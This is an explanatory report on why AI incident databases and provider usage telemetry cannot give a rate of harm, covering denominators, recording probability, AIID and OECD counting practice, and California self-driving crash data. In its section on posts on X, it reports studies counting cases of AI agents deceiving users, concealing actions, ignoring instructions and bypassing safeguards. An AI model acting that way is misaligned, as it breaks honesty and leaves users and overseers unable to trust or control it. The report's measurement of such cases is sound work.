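# Why neither AI incident databases nor provider usage data give a rate of harm

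## What a harm rate needs and what each source supplies

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems drive taxis, screen job applicants, monitor intensive care patients and hold conversations with hundreds of millions of people. Researchers who want to know how often these uses end in harm have two main sources. Incident databases are public collections of events in which an AI system allegedly caused or nearly caused harm. Editors and software compile them mostly from news reports. Usage telemetry is the data that a provider's own systems log about use, including user counts and automated labels on conversations.

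A harm rate is the share of all uses of a given AI system in a given way that end in harm. In 2026 the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents, and a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) held 9,218, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). Neither total can be turned into a rate without the number of uses behind it. OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of the users active in a given week show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent in their conversations. This percentage is not a harm rate either, because it comes without any record of what happened to those users.

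Public databases hold only what someone reported publicly or volunteered, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out, while developers can collect full data on their own systems, which outsiders cannot analyse. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the collection of usage data as inconsistent and rarely standardised.

### The terms

A harm rate is the number of harms divided by the number of opportunities for harm, over a stated period. Those opportunities are called the exposure, and can be counted in miles driven, users, conversations or decisions. In *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, the management scholar Michael Santoro (2026) calls the lack of exposure figures the denominator problem and ranks it as the most important unsolved measurement challenge in the field. He makes an exception for self-driving cars, because regulators can count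 the miles they drive.

The numerator is also a problem because it depends on recording probability, the chance that someone notices a harm, attributes it to AI and enters it in a given record. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass through to enter a public database. The harm has to be detectable, someone has to recognise it as an AI failure, a record has to exist and survive, the record has to reach a person who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's definition of an incident. Because the losses compound, about 26% of harms would enter the database if each filter let through 80% of what reached it, and fewer than 2% would if each let through 50%.

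Those losses vary by company and by type of harm. Databases over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares incidents with corporate disclosures. Slow harms such as growing dependency rarely produce a single event to report. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its own collection of 1,331 incidents involving children.

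Outcome data record what happened to people after they used or were affected by an AI system, such as injury, loss or illness. The baseline is the harm the same people would have experienced without the AI system.

### Why a doubled count can mean three things

Write E for exposure, r for the harm rate and p for the recording probability. On average, E uses produce E × r harms, and a fraction p of those harms reach the record. The expected number of recorded incidents, C, is therefore:

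C = E × r × p

The equation assumes that every entry is a real harm and appears only once. Actual databases are less strict, and the AI Incident Database, for example, accepts alleged harms and near-harms. But the main difficulty would remain even if the count included only real harms and no duplicates.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a chatbot has 100 million uses in a year, 10 uses in every million end in harm, and 2% of harms reach a database. That year there are 1,000 harms, and the database gains 20 entries. Suppose it then gains 40 entries the next year.

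| Scenario | Uses (E) | Harms per million uses (r) | Recording probability (p) | Harms that occurred | Recorded incidents (C) | Recorded incidents per million uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 100 million | 10 | 2% | 1,000 | 20 | 0.2 |
| Year 2, more use | 200 million | 10 | 2% | 2,000 | 40 | 0.2 |
| Year 2, more harm per use | 100 million | 20 | 2% | 2,000 | 40 | 0.4 |
| Year 2, better recording | 100 million | 10 | 4% | 1,000 | 40 | 0.4 |

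If the increase comes from more use, twice as many people are harmed, but the chatbot is no more dangerous per use. If it comes from more harm per use, the chatbot has become more dangerous. If it comes from better recording, only the attention of journalists and volunteers has changed. These causes can also combine. Four times the use at half the harm per use would also give 40 entries, even though the chatbot had become safer. Santoro works through the same doubling and observes that the explanations have radically different policy implications.

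Some published analyses draw conclusions about the rate from the count. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, attributed a surge in recorded incidents to wider deployment and use, and took the surge as a sign that current approaches to harm prevention may be falling short. If wider use explains the surge, E rose, and r may have stayed the same or fallen. The inference is easier to defend as a claim about total harm, E × r, because if use doubles while safeguards hold the rate steady, twice as many people are hurt.

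*Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* (Brennan, Bannick and colleagues, 2021) sets out the standard model for data such as injuries, in which the mean of the recorded count is the true rate of events multiplied by the probability of reporting. The count alone therefore can't distinguish many events that people seldom report from a few that they usually report. It is also always consistent with people having reported every event, which would make the count complete.

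Waiting for more data does not help either. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022), which studies problems that residents report to their city, proves that as the observation period lengthens, the number of observed incidents per unit of time converges to that same kind of product. A longer series gives a more exact value for the product, but an analyst still needs information from outside the counts to split it, as *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (2018) also concludes.

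### What telemetry can and cannot fill in

A provider starts from the other end. It logs the uses themselves and can sort them by content. Let π be the share of interactions that are risky, h1 the chance that harm follows a risky interaction, and h0 the chance that harm follows any other. The harm rate is then a weighted average:

r = π × h1 + (1 − π) × h0

Telemetry supplies E and an estimate of π, which is subject to the errors of the classifier that does the sorting. It does not supply h1 or h0, because both depend on events in people's lives after the log stops.

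If π is OpenAI's 0.15% and one user's week counts as one interaction, a million user-weeks contain 1,500 risky ones. The harm probabilities here are invented, and they assume that harm follows only risky user-weeks. If harm follows one in 1,000 of them, r is 1.5 per million. If it follows one in 100, r is 15 per million. The telemetry would be identical in both cases.

Even a very small harm rate in the unflagged weeks (h0) can produce more harm than all the flagged weeks. If one in 100,000 of the other 998,500 user-weeks also ended in harm, perhaps through bad medical advice that the classifier isn't built to detect, that would add about 10 harms per million user-weeks, more than six times the contribution of the risky weeks in the milder case.

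Mengesha and colleagues derived about as much as public telemetry allows. They estimated how many US conversations about suicidal thoughts or self-harm contained an unsuitable response, meaning that an AI system encouraged those thoughts or failed to discourage them. Using OpenAI's 0.15% figure, published user numbers, market shares and OpenAI's own test results, they estimated about 4 million such conversations in 2024, roughly 2.4 million of them with unsuitable responses, and about 12 million in 2025, roughly 4 million of them with unsuitable responses. The number of conversations with an unsuitable response thus grew, while their share fell from 60% to about a third.

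These estimates are rough because they apply ChatGPT's figures to every other chatbot, and the team rates its confidence as medium. They also describe only how the systems responded. An unsuitable response is a proxy measure, an observable stand-in for something the analyst cannot observe, and the inputs contain no information about how many of those 4 million conversations preceded an injury.

### Why dividing one source by the other falls short

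The obvious remedy is to take the count from the databases and the exposure from the providers, and divide. From C = E × r × p it follows that:

C / E = r × p

The result is a reporting rate. In the first year of the invented example it is 0.2 per million uses, one-fiftieth of the true harm rate of 10 per million. As the last column of the table shows, the reporting rate stays at 0.2 in the year of more use and rises to 0.4 in the other two years. It can therefore distinguish more use from the other two changes, but it can't distinguish more harm per use from better recording.

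Medicines regulators have long used this quotient. *Guidance for Industry* (March 2005), in which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advises companies on monitoring drugs after approval, recommends dividing the number of spontaneous reports from across the country by an estimate of national patient exposure. It then warns that such reporting rates "can by no means be considered incidence rates", which measure new cases among the people exposed.

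A database of reports cannot be used to calculate even the number of reports per unit of exposure if it has no exposure figures. *Disproportionality analysis of adverse event reporting with aspirin, statins, and their co-exposure*, which covers reports to the FDA from 2004 to 2025, states that it cannot estimate incidence or absolute risk because it lacks those figures.

A reporting rate still has two uses. Because p cannot exceed 1, r must be at least C / E, provided that the entries are genuine and that both figures cover the same systems, places and period. A worldwide count of press reports divided by one company's users does not meet that condition. And if p holds steady from one year to the next, the reporting rate changes by the same proportion as the harm rate, which is why Mengesha and colleagues prefer trends to absolute figures. It is doubtful that p holds steady for chatbots.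 The FDA lists publicity and the newness of a product among the things that alter how often people report, and chatbots are both new and widely publicized.

Putting the two equations together shows what is still missing:

C / E = p × [π × h1 + (1 − π) × h0]

The databases give C, and the providers could give E and an approximate π. That leaves one equation with three unknowns, p, h1 and h0, and neither a larger database nor a longer log would remove any of them. Researchers could find all three with outcome data. If they followed up a representative sample of risky and other interactions and counted how many of each ended in harm, they could estimate h1 and h0, compute r, and then obtain p by division.

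### A rate is not yet an effect

Even a correct harm rate would not show how much harm AI causes. Suppose that 20 in every million users of a system come to harm in a year. If 5 in every million would have come to harm without it, the system causes 15 of the 20 cases. If 25 would have, the system prevents harm on balance, even if its users can point to many distressing cases. According to Santoro, better logging could give a clean rate of adverse outcomes per AI-assisted decision, but showing that AI caused them takes a controlled comparison with unassisted care. Mengesha and colleagues likewise say a full analysis should subtract the harm AI avoids by displacing other causes of harm.

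The baseline matters most where telemetry looks most alarming. People who discuss suicide with a chatbot would be at raised risk even without one, so a high h1 could reflect their existing risk as much as anything the chatbot told them.

Even detailed logs do not show what would have happened without the AI. Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025), in *A global log for medical AI*, recorded every prediction of a model that warns intensive-care staff at the University Hospital of Bern of circulatory and respiratory failure. In the four hours after a circulatory alarm, staff ordered a blood lactate test 74% of the time, against 60% in comparison periods without an alarm. The alarm may have prompted the test, or the patient's decline may have set off the alarm and separately worried the doctor. The team says it cannot tell from its records which explanation is right. The model was running inside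 a randomised trial that compares care with and without the alerts, and such a comparison can supply a baseline.

### The choice of exposure unit

So far E has stood for "uses", but there is no agreed definition of one use. In healthcare, Santoro identifies three possible units, each of which gives a different rate for the same harms. The first is the model output, meaning every prediction or score, whether or not a clinician sees it. The second is the AI-assisted decision, where the system makes a recommendation and a clinician responds. The third is the patient encounter in which AI is active in any capacity.

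The Bern records show how much a harm rate depends on its denominator. The model recalculated its scores every five minutes, and Noori and colleagues logged 223,840 outputs for 212 admissions, more than a thousand per admission. If four of those patients had come to harm and clinicians had responded to 2,000 alerts (both numbers are invented), the harm rate would be 1.9% per admission, 0.2% per assisted decision and 0.0018% per output. If the model recalculated every minute instead, the rate per output would fall to a fifth of that, even with the same harm to the same patients.

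Comparisons between systems have the same problem. At Mount Sinai in New York, the team logged 2,914,264 outputs from a model that predicts missed appointments. These covered 791,319 patients, or fewer than four outputs per patient. If one in 100 patients were harmed at each site, the harm rate per output would be nearly 290 times lower in Bern than at Mount Sinai. The 223,840 outputs also provide less evidence than 223,840 patients would, so Noori and colleagues treat them as repeated measurements of the same people.

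Encounters are the easiest denominator to approximate from existing data, in Santoro's account, but they lump together cases where AI was trivial and cases where it drove the judgment. Decisions come closest to the moment when AI shapes care, but most electronic health records do not flag them. Outputs are plentiful, but current hospital systems cannot trace a given outcome back to one of them. Outside medicine, the easiest figure to obtain may not measure what a harm rate needs. An estimated 99% of Fortune 500 companies use applicant tracking software, but nobody knows how many individual hiring decisions AI shapes.

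To measure exposure to a drug, the FDA prefers to count patients or how long they were exposed, and accepts prescriptions or kilograms sold only when patient-level estimates are unavailable. A count of messages sent to a chatbot is more like kilograms sold, because it measures total use without showing how many people used the chatbot or for how long.

No unit is right for every purpose, so an analyst has to state which one they chose. Mengesha and colleagues propose a template for this, which counts the risk events in a given period among specified subjects with a specified opportunity for harm. The wording matters in their own case because OpenAI's 0.15% refers to users in a week, while their question concerned conversations in a year. To convert one to the other, they had to accept that a single user may hold several such conversations and that a conversation lasting more than a week may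 be counted more than once.

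## What incident databases count

The numerator of a harm rate should be a number of harms, but incident databases count entries, and each entry results from decisions that editors or software make about news stories. Those decisions differ greatly between the AI Incident Database (AIID) and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. The OECD's monitor recorded 435 incidents in one month of early 2026, while AIID has 362 for all of 2025.

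### How an event becomes an entry

Members of the public submit reports to the AI Incident Database (AIID). Most are press articles, but they also include legal allegations and other public disclosures. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) credits 96 named submitters with helping to gather about 3,300 reports from 1,200 web domains. An editor checks each report against the database's definition of an incident, "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" that implicates an AI system. One entry, for example, covers Uber's self-driving cars running red lights.

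The definition of an incident requires an event. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) describes at least nine reports about Israeli security forces using facial recognition at checkpoints for Palestinians. The editors held these reports back until someone could document a case of the system misidentifying a person, so a system can affect people every day without adding to the incident count. The paper proposes a second tier, called issues, for risks that have not yet led to a known harm.

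If a report passes, the editor either attaches it to an existing incident or opens a new one with its own number. In *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, Ledford (2025) downloaded the whole database on 1 August 2024 and found 3,545 reports grouped into 721 incidents, an average of about five reports per incident.

The OECD's monitor uses software for these steps. According to Ledford, in August 2024 a commercial service called Event Registry collected news from around the world, grouped the articles into incidents and classified the harms automatically. The monitor then took each incident's headline and summary from the article on the most visited website.

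By 2026, AI was writing both the summaries and a published explanation of each label. The explanation in the OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) mentions five possible labels: incident, hazard (a credible risk of future harm), complementary information, beneficial use and unrelated. A notice on each entry warns readers not to treat the contents as the OECD's official views.

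Similar stories can receive different labels. The OECD's *OpenAI and Apollo Research Warn of Deceptive Behaviors in Advanced AI Models* (2025) groups articles about research into AI models that deceive people. The software labelled one article a hazard and another complementary information. The stated reason was that the second mainly presented research findings.

The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository indexes similar public reports by its own methods. The AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) uses a language model to classify AIID's reports by type of risk, cause and severity. It doesn't collect events itself, so any event that AIID missed is missing from the tracker too.

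### Current totals, and why past years change

The AI Incident Database opened to the public in November 2020 and took almost four years to reach the 721 incidents that Ledford downloaded. Mengesha and colleagues found 1,460 in 2026. On 21 September 2026, the newest entry on the database's home page was number 1697, but that is a serial number, not a total.

Mengesha and colleagues reported 9,218 incidents in the OECD's monitor. The OECD's search page lists about 18,712 results, roughly twice as many, but that figure includes hazards and depends on the search settings.

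AIID's count for 2025 has risen from 346 incidents in an earlier tally to 362, and its count for 2024 currently stands at 233. The yearly figures change because the database files incidents under the year in which they occurred, and editors keep finding old ones. On 16 September 2026, for example, it received a report about a police lieutenant in Kansas who used a licence-plate reader system to monitor his estranged wife. A local television station had covered his arrest in October 2022. On the same day, the database received a report about a knife attack on three boys in Zürich in October 2024. The attacker was about to stand trial, and the indictment described how he had used ChatGPT to plan the attack. These reports add to the counts for 2022 and 2024 respectively.

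The most recent year is therefore always the least complete. The rise from 2024 to 2025 was 48% in the earlier tally and 55% in the later one, and it could still change.

Which incidents get added also depends on what people look for. Two of the five newest entries on that September page concerned police officers misusing the same brand of licence-plate reader, in incidents years apart. Perhaps one case prompted someone to search for others. If so, that kind of misuse became more likely to be recorded without any change in how often it happens.

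Editors' time also limits the count. The AI Incident Database added just over sixty incidents in June and July 2025, according to its blog. McGregor and colleagues warned in 2022 that recording every event by hand would quickly overwhelm the people doing it. If harms grew faster than the editors' capacity, the count would understate the growth.

The OECD charts incidents as a share of all AI news. It notes that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of that news. Using AI news as the denominator corrects for the general rise in coverage of AI, but it doesn't account for how much AI is used. A month with many product launches would lower the share even if the number of people harmed stayed the same.

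### What one entry stands for

Adding up entries makes less sense because they differ so much in size, from a single sentence in one patient's file to a scandal that brought down a government.

| Entry | Database | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Incident 1695 | AIID | One Australian patient, in whose medical record an AI note-taker reportedly inserted a false claim of drug use |
| Incident 1691 | AIID | Three five-year-old boys seriously injured in the Zürich attack |
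| Incident 711 | AIID | A US investigation of Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents |
| Incident 101 | AIID | Thousands of Dutch families wrongly accused of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm |
| Barclays job cuts | OECD monitor | A 5% reduction in the bank's workforce |
| *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents* | OECD monitor | More than 300 separate cases from one month |

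The database's own editors, Paeth and colleagues, find the Dutch entry problematic because nobody knows exactly when the faulty algorithm entered the process, or when the harm ended for families whose children went into foster care. Counting each family as a separate incident would have added thousands of entries to the database. The OECD's software similarly classed the Barclays job losses as a harm to a group of people and recorded them as one incident.

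A popular chatbot can make the same mistake with thousands of people. McGregor and colleagues introduced the "variant" to handle such repeated incidents. A variant has the same causes as a known incident, produces similar harms and involves the same AI system. It is listed under the original incident with an extra digit, so the third variant of incident 50 would be 50.3. The editors don't have to investigate each repeat from scratch, and they acknowledge that text and image generators produce "thousands of unreported incidents" of this kind.

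Grouping similar failures as variants of one incident makes sense for a catalogue of failures, but it makes the count a weaker measure of harm. The database may hold one incident whether a chatbot gives the same dangerous advice to ten people or to ten thousand. In the identity C = E × r × p, the recording probability p then falls as the harm becomes more common.

Reviewers disagree about severity, so weighting entries by it may not solve the problem. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently rated 10 AIID incidents on 10 types of harm. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Several language models matched the reviewers' agreed ratings at least that closely, so automation may do no worse than people. But a total weighted by such ratings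 would depend heavily on who or what did the rating. The test was very small, and MIT plans a larger one.

### Which harms reach the news

*Whose Risks Count?* gives evidence that databases over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies. The five newest AIID entries in September 2026 are consistent with this, though so few entries prove little. Three came from the United States and one from Australia, and only the Zürich case came from a source in a language other than English.

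Ledford examined how well the two databases capture harm to workers. The OECD's monitor returned 600 incidents affecting workers in the United States between January 2023 and August 2024, based on 6,744 news reports. AIID has no filter for workers, so Ledford searched its full text for terms such as "hiring" and "worker death", read the results, and found only 57 relevant incidents in the database's whole history. The periods and criteria differ, so the two counts aren't directly comparable, but an analyst would still get a very different impression of the problem depending on which database they used.

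The incidents involving workers in the OECD's monitor were concentrated in arts and entertainment, where the Hollywood strikes had attracted heavy coverage. Ledford observes that the number of news reports per incident varies between industries regardless of their actual exposure to AI-related harm. Actors and screenwriters are more newsworthy than warehouse staff. In August 2024, the monitor also marked 25% of all its incidents, and 35% of those involving workers, as future threats, meaning that the harm had not yet happened.

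News coverage also favours sudden events over slow ones. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, published in October 2026, gives the clearest evidence because its authors read and coded each of their 1,331 incidents involving children. The OECD's monitor supplied 1,143 of them, AIAAIC 141 and AIID 47, so the results largely reflect what the OECD's software picks up.

Sexualization, which includes fake nude images of classmates, was the most common harm to individual children, with 316 incidents. Addiction or compulsive use had 79. Desensitization and stigmatization were in the codebook, but no incident received either code, partly because each incident could have only one code for harm to an individual, so a conspicuous harm would displace a less obvious one. The study warns against reading its ranking as a ranking of harms among children. Its "prevalence" means frequency within its own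 collection, not among children who use AI.

### Counting posts on X instead

The Loss of Control Observatory searches posts on X, rather than press reports, for cases where an AI system appears to have acted against its user's wishes or concealed what it was doing. Such cases rarely make the news, but software developers often post screenshots of them on X. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, runs the observatory with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute.

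For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched X for posts that mentioned AI together with words suggesting deception or alarm, and kept only those with an image or a link to a shared chatbot conversation. This produced 3,391,950 posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. A cheap language model discarded the clearly irrelevant ones, which left 183,420. A stronger model then scored the evidence in each remaining post from 0 to 9, and 895 posts scored at least 5. Merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents.

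The total is sensitive to the cut-off. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, the lowest passing score, which allows for partial evidence or minor behaviour. A cut-off of 6 would have left 182. The team checked the scoring against human judgment on 52 test posts, and the model's scores agreed with the reviewers' consensus slightly better than the two reviewers' scores had agreed with each other (0.77 against 0.70). This supports the scoring, but it can't show that every screenshot is authentic, and the team accepts that some may not be.

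The monthly count rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, almost a fivefold increase. To check whether people were simply posting more, the team counted the posts that passed the first screening, which rose 1.7-fold, and negative posts about AI in general, which rose 1.3-fold. More posting therefore seems unable to explain the whole rise. But neither comparison measures how much people used AI agents, the systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say the increase may come from a greater propensity to misbehave (r), more use of agents (E), or more attention to good evidence (p).

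Later figures have the same limitation. The British newspaper Eastern Eye, in *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026), reported that the Observatory had recorded more than 1,600 incidents so far in 2026, including over 300 in July, nearly double the number for June. Software developers had posted most of them. The Observatory thinks its figures are probably too low because it relies on people noticing an incident and reporting it on X.

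The Observatory's own paper had already counted 319 incidents between 9 February and 12 March when the OECD's monitor called the July figure a record surge. Unless the method changed, July was a return to roughly the February–March level after a quieter June. Without data on how much people used agents each month, nobody can tell whether the systems behaved better in June or developers just used them less.

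The two kinds of database also count each other's material in incompatible ways. The OECD's monitor recorded the July cases as one entry and the Observatory's first 698 as another, titled *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026). The AI-generated explanation for the July entry describes the harms as "direct and significant", but the Observatory told Eastern Eye that most of its incidents had caused no significant real-world harm.

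### Dividing ChatGPT's incidents by its users

ChatGPT offers the best chance of turning an AIID count into a rate, because it is a single product with a published number of users. AIID holds 35 incidents from 2025 that name it. In October of that year OpenAI put its weekly users at about 800 million. The division gives:

35 / 800,000,000 ≈ 0.044 per million

This is one incident for every 23 million weekly users, but it compares a full year of incidents with a single week's users. If ChatGPT had had 800 million users in every week of 2025, the total would have been 41.6 billion user-weeks, with 0.84 incidents per billion. ChatGPT had fewer users earlier in the year, so the correct figure is somewhat higher.

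The quotient is a reporting rate, r × p, the rate at which someone's use of ChatGPT leads to an entry in AIID. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that suggest how far the number of harms could exceed 35. The 35 entries would represent about 130 harms if each filter let through 80% of cases, and about 2,200 if each let through half. Both pass rates are assumptions, and the true one could lie outside that range.

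OpenAI's data suggest that 35 is a small part of the total. The company reports signs of suicidal planning or intent in 0.15% of weekly users, which is about 1.2 million people a week out of 800 million. If ChatGPT contributed to a harm in one in 100,000 of those weekly cases (an invented proportion), there would be 12 such harms a week and more than 600 a year.

The numerator also includes more than confirmed harm to users. An entry that names ChatGPT may rest on an allegation, and the person harmed may never have used it. For example, the three boys injured in the Zürich attack, which belongs to 2024 and so isn't among the 35, do not appear in any count of ChatGPT's users. Dividing incidents like that by the number of users therefore does not give a user's risk of being harmed. The attacker might also have found another way to plan the attack.

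### What the editors want from a count

Paeth and colleagues say AIID's purpose is to reduce the chance that similar incidents happen again, so its editors could fairly say they never set out to measure a rate. In August 2026 Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton likewise wrote on the AI Incident Database blog that incident data is most valuable when people use it to prevent repeats. For that purpose one well-documented failure can be enough. A hospital choosing an AI note-taker can learn from the Australian patient's case without knowing how many other records contain false claims, and a hundred identical reports would add little. Paeth and colleagues also argue that uncertainty about facts and causes shouldn't discourage AI incident reporting, just as it hasn't stopped people in aviation or cybersecurity from collecting reports.

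The reply is a persuasive defence of the databases, and it puts the responsibility on those who quote the totals as measures of danger. A more modest use of a total is as a lower bound on the harm that has occurred. This is usually reasonable for AIID. Missing reports, variants and entries that cover thousands of people all make the count lower than the number of people harmed, and they probably outweigh the near misses and unproven allegations that raise it. The OECD's total is a less reliable lower bound, because a quarter of its incidents in 2024 were future threats. The Observatory's count is a lower bound on reported misbehaviour, only a small part of which caused serious harm.

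Even a sound lower bound doesn't show how far above it the true number is. An outsider can check that only where someone else has counted the same events more completely, as US regulators do with self-driving car crashes.

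## Self-driving cars: press-sourced incidents checked against mandatory reports

Santoro says the denominator problem doesn't apply to self-driving cars because the companies that run them must report both crashes and miles. The mandatory crash reports are more complete than AIID, so outsiders can use them to check how well AIID tracks crashes. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared AIID with California's collision reports and found little correlation between the two.

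### What the companies must report

During the years the study covers, every company testing autonomous vehicles on California's public roads had to report any collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days and file a yearly total of the miles its cars drove in autonomous mode. Companies that failed to comply faced penalties, so the record did not depend on press coverage.

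California DMV has since changed its rules, announcing the changes on 28 April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Some provisions took effect immediately, and others are being phased in. Under the testing rules, companies now send California DMV the full crash reports they file with the federal government, on the federal timetable. Starting 120 days after the rules take effect, companies report mileage monthly, listing each vehicle's miles and separating testing with a driver on board from driverless testing.

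A company that had no collisions in a reporting period must tell the DMV so, which means a zero in the DMV data is a report of no collisions. In AIID's self-driving series, 57% of months contain no incident, and an empty month can mean either that nothing happened or that nobody submitted a report.

The old mileage reports came from companies testing self-driving cars. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* now also requires crash reports and quarterly mileage from companies in commercial service. The California Legislature had considered a similar bill, AB 3061, in its 2023–24 session, covering both testing and deployment. Both texts suggest that the older mileage figures left out commercial robotaxi trips.

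The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), sets the federal reporting duty in its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01*. The order applies to the manufacturers and operators it names. It covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human supervises. NHTSA issued the current version on 24 April 2025, and it took effect on 16 June 2025.

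According to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes*, companies must report a crash on a public road if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it and the crash had one of several serious outcomes, including a death, a trip to hospital or an air bag deployment. In a May 2026 notice, *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, NHTSA sought approval to reinstate this data collection for three years, with modifications. If NHTSA rescinds its reporting order, companies in California must still follow the June 2025 version.

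NHTSA uses the reports to look for patterns that may point to a safety defect, which it can do without knowing the mileage. Calculating a rate is harder. Mandatory reports contain errors too. NHTSA found that companies had labelled Level 2 systems as automated driving systems, and vice versa. It has also changed its charts to count the system in use before the crash rather than the system installed in the car, so older and newer charts are not directly comparable.

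### The press record against the state's record

Abraham and colleagues used 75 AIID incidents involving autonomous vehicles, based on 565 press reports, from July 2014 to February 2025. They also had 793 collision reports from California, which they treated as the nearest available thing to the truth. They compared the two records over what they describe as 85 shared months, from January 2019 to February 2025.

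Those dates span only 74 months, and the study does not explain the difference. If the other eleven months fall after the AIID series ended, the comparison would have counted them as months without a press incident, and the measured agreement would be too low.

| Measure | AIID | California collision reports |
|---|---|---|
| Events per month | 0–4 | 0–22 |
| Shifts in the average level | 3 | 5 |
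| Change after the robotaxi company Cruise stopped operating in October 2023 | Slight rise, not statistically significant | Cruise's collisions fell from 6–8 a month to near zero |

The correlation between the monthly counts was 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means the two rise and fall in perfect proportion. One count therefore accounts for about 1.5% (0.123 squared) of the variation in the other.

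Late reporting could hide a stronger relationship, since press reports followed the event by an average of 170 days. Abraham and colleagues therefore shifted the AIID series by up to six months in either direction. The strongest correlation was 0.199, with AIID two months behind, which accounts for only 4% of the variation. No shift produced a statistically significant correlation.

A correlation this low doesn't prove that the press chooses collisions erratically. Suppose California averages ten collisions a month, with a standard deviation of five (an invented figure), and AIID records each with the same 6% probability. AIID would then add an average of 0.6 incidents a month, close to its actual average, and which months had one would depend on chance. The expected correlation would be only about 0.37. The observed correlation is lower still, but counts this small would track monthly changes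 in collisions poorly even if the recording probability never varied.

The second test compared labels instead of counts. Abraham and colleagues sorted each month into one of six phases of risk, from no evidence of incidents to persistent and uncontrolled harm, and did this separately for each record. The labels matched in 15.3% of months, or 13 out of 85. Given how often each record used each label, chance would have produced 9.7%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance two sets of labels achieve:

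kappa = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

The kappa of 0.062 is barely above 0, the level expected by chance, and far from 1, which is perfect agreement. This is partly due to the design, which made perfect agreement impossible. AIID had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, and all of those months were labeled "no evidence", a label the state's record never received. In the other 39 months, agreement was better but still weak. The labels matched 13 times, or 33%, where chance would give roughly 21% if the state's labels were spread evenly.

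The third test used an algorithm that finds the months when a series moves to a new average level. It found five shifts in the state's record, in April 2020, February 2021, December 2021, August 2023 and November 2024. It found three in AIID, and only those in February 2021 and November 2024 matched shifts in the state's record. Abraham and colleagues think the shifts absent from AIID probably reflect changes in testing during the pandemic and the suspension of Cruise.

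Cruise took its cars off the road in October 2023 after one of them struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet. This caused the largest drop in exposure in the period, and Cruise's collisions almost disappeared from the state's record. But the AIID series rose slightly in the following six months, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to a surge of press coverage.

The same pattern appears across the 17 events the study lists, such as fatal crashes and new regulations. The study predicts whether each event should raise or lower risk. The AIID series rose after four of the eight events expected to lower risk and fell after four of the nine expected to raise it. None of the changes was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

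The two records also give a rough estimate of the probability that a collision is recorded in AIID. California's file averages about ten collisions a month, so the 48 months from December 2020 to November 2024 would contain about 480. AIID holds 39 self-driving incidents from the same months, about 8% as many. The share of California collisions recorded in AIID must be lower, since some of the 39 incidents happened elsewhere or were not collisions.

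### Tesla, Arizona and a navigation app

The comparison would be fairer if both records covered the same cars in the same place. Later in the study, Abraham and colleagues say they filtered out Tesla, whose cars drive under human supervision, and concentrated on California. But they seem to have done this only for their own reading of the incidents, not for the correlation or the other tests.

The appendix rates all 75 incidents for severity. Of the three rated most serious, one concerns allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance software, and another concerns the navigation app Waze during a wildfire in 2017. Neither could appear in a file of collisions by autonomous test cars. The appendix also counts the death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car in Arizona in 2018 among the incidents in the database. The appendix itself states that the incidents come from several jurisdictions,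 while the miles come only from California.

The third serious incident is the Cruise crash, which the appendix dates to January 2023, nine months too early. If the monthly series uses that date, it puts the most consequential crash of the period in the wrong month.

These problems weaken the study's main result, because some of the disagreement between the records comes from comparing different things and the study doesn't report how much. They probably don't reverse the result, since the state's record is so much larger and Cruise's steep drop doesn't appear in AIID. A better test would check whether AIID has an entry for each of the 793 collisions. That would measure the recording probability directly and show which kinds of collision the press ignores.

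A press-sourced count of self-driving incidents cannot yet be weighted by injury. Abraham and colleagues explain that the severity field they borrowed rates an incident's importance for national security. It classes 33 of the 75 incidents as negligible and 39 as minor, and none as the highest category, even though the series includes fatal crashes.

### The rate per mile

Abraham and colleagues had mileage figures for the 48 months from December 2020 to November 2024. Companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in that time. Dividing the 39 AIID incidents by those miles gives 1.67 incidents per million miles.

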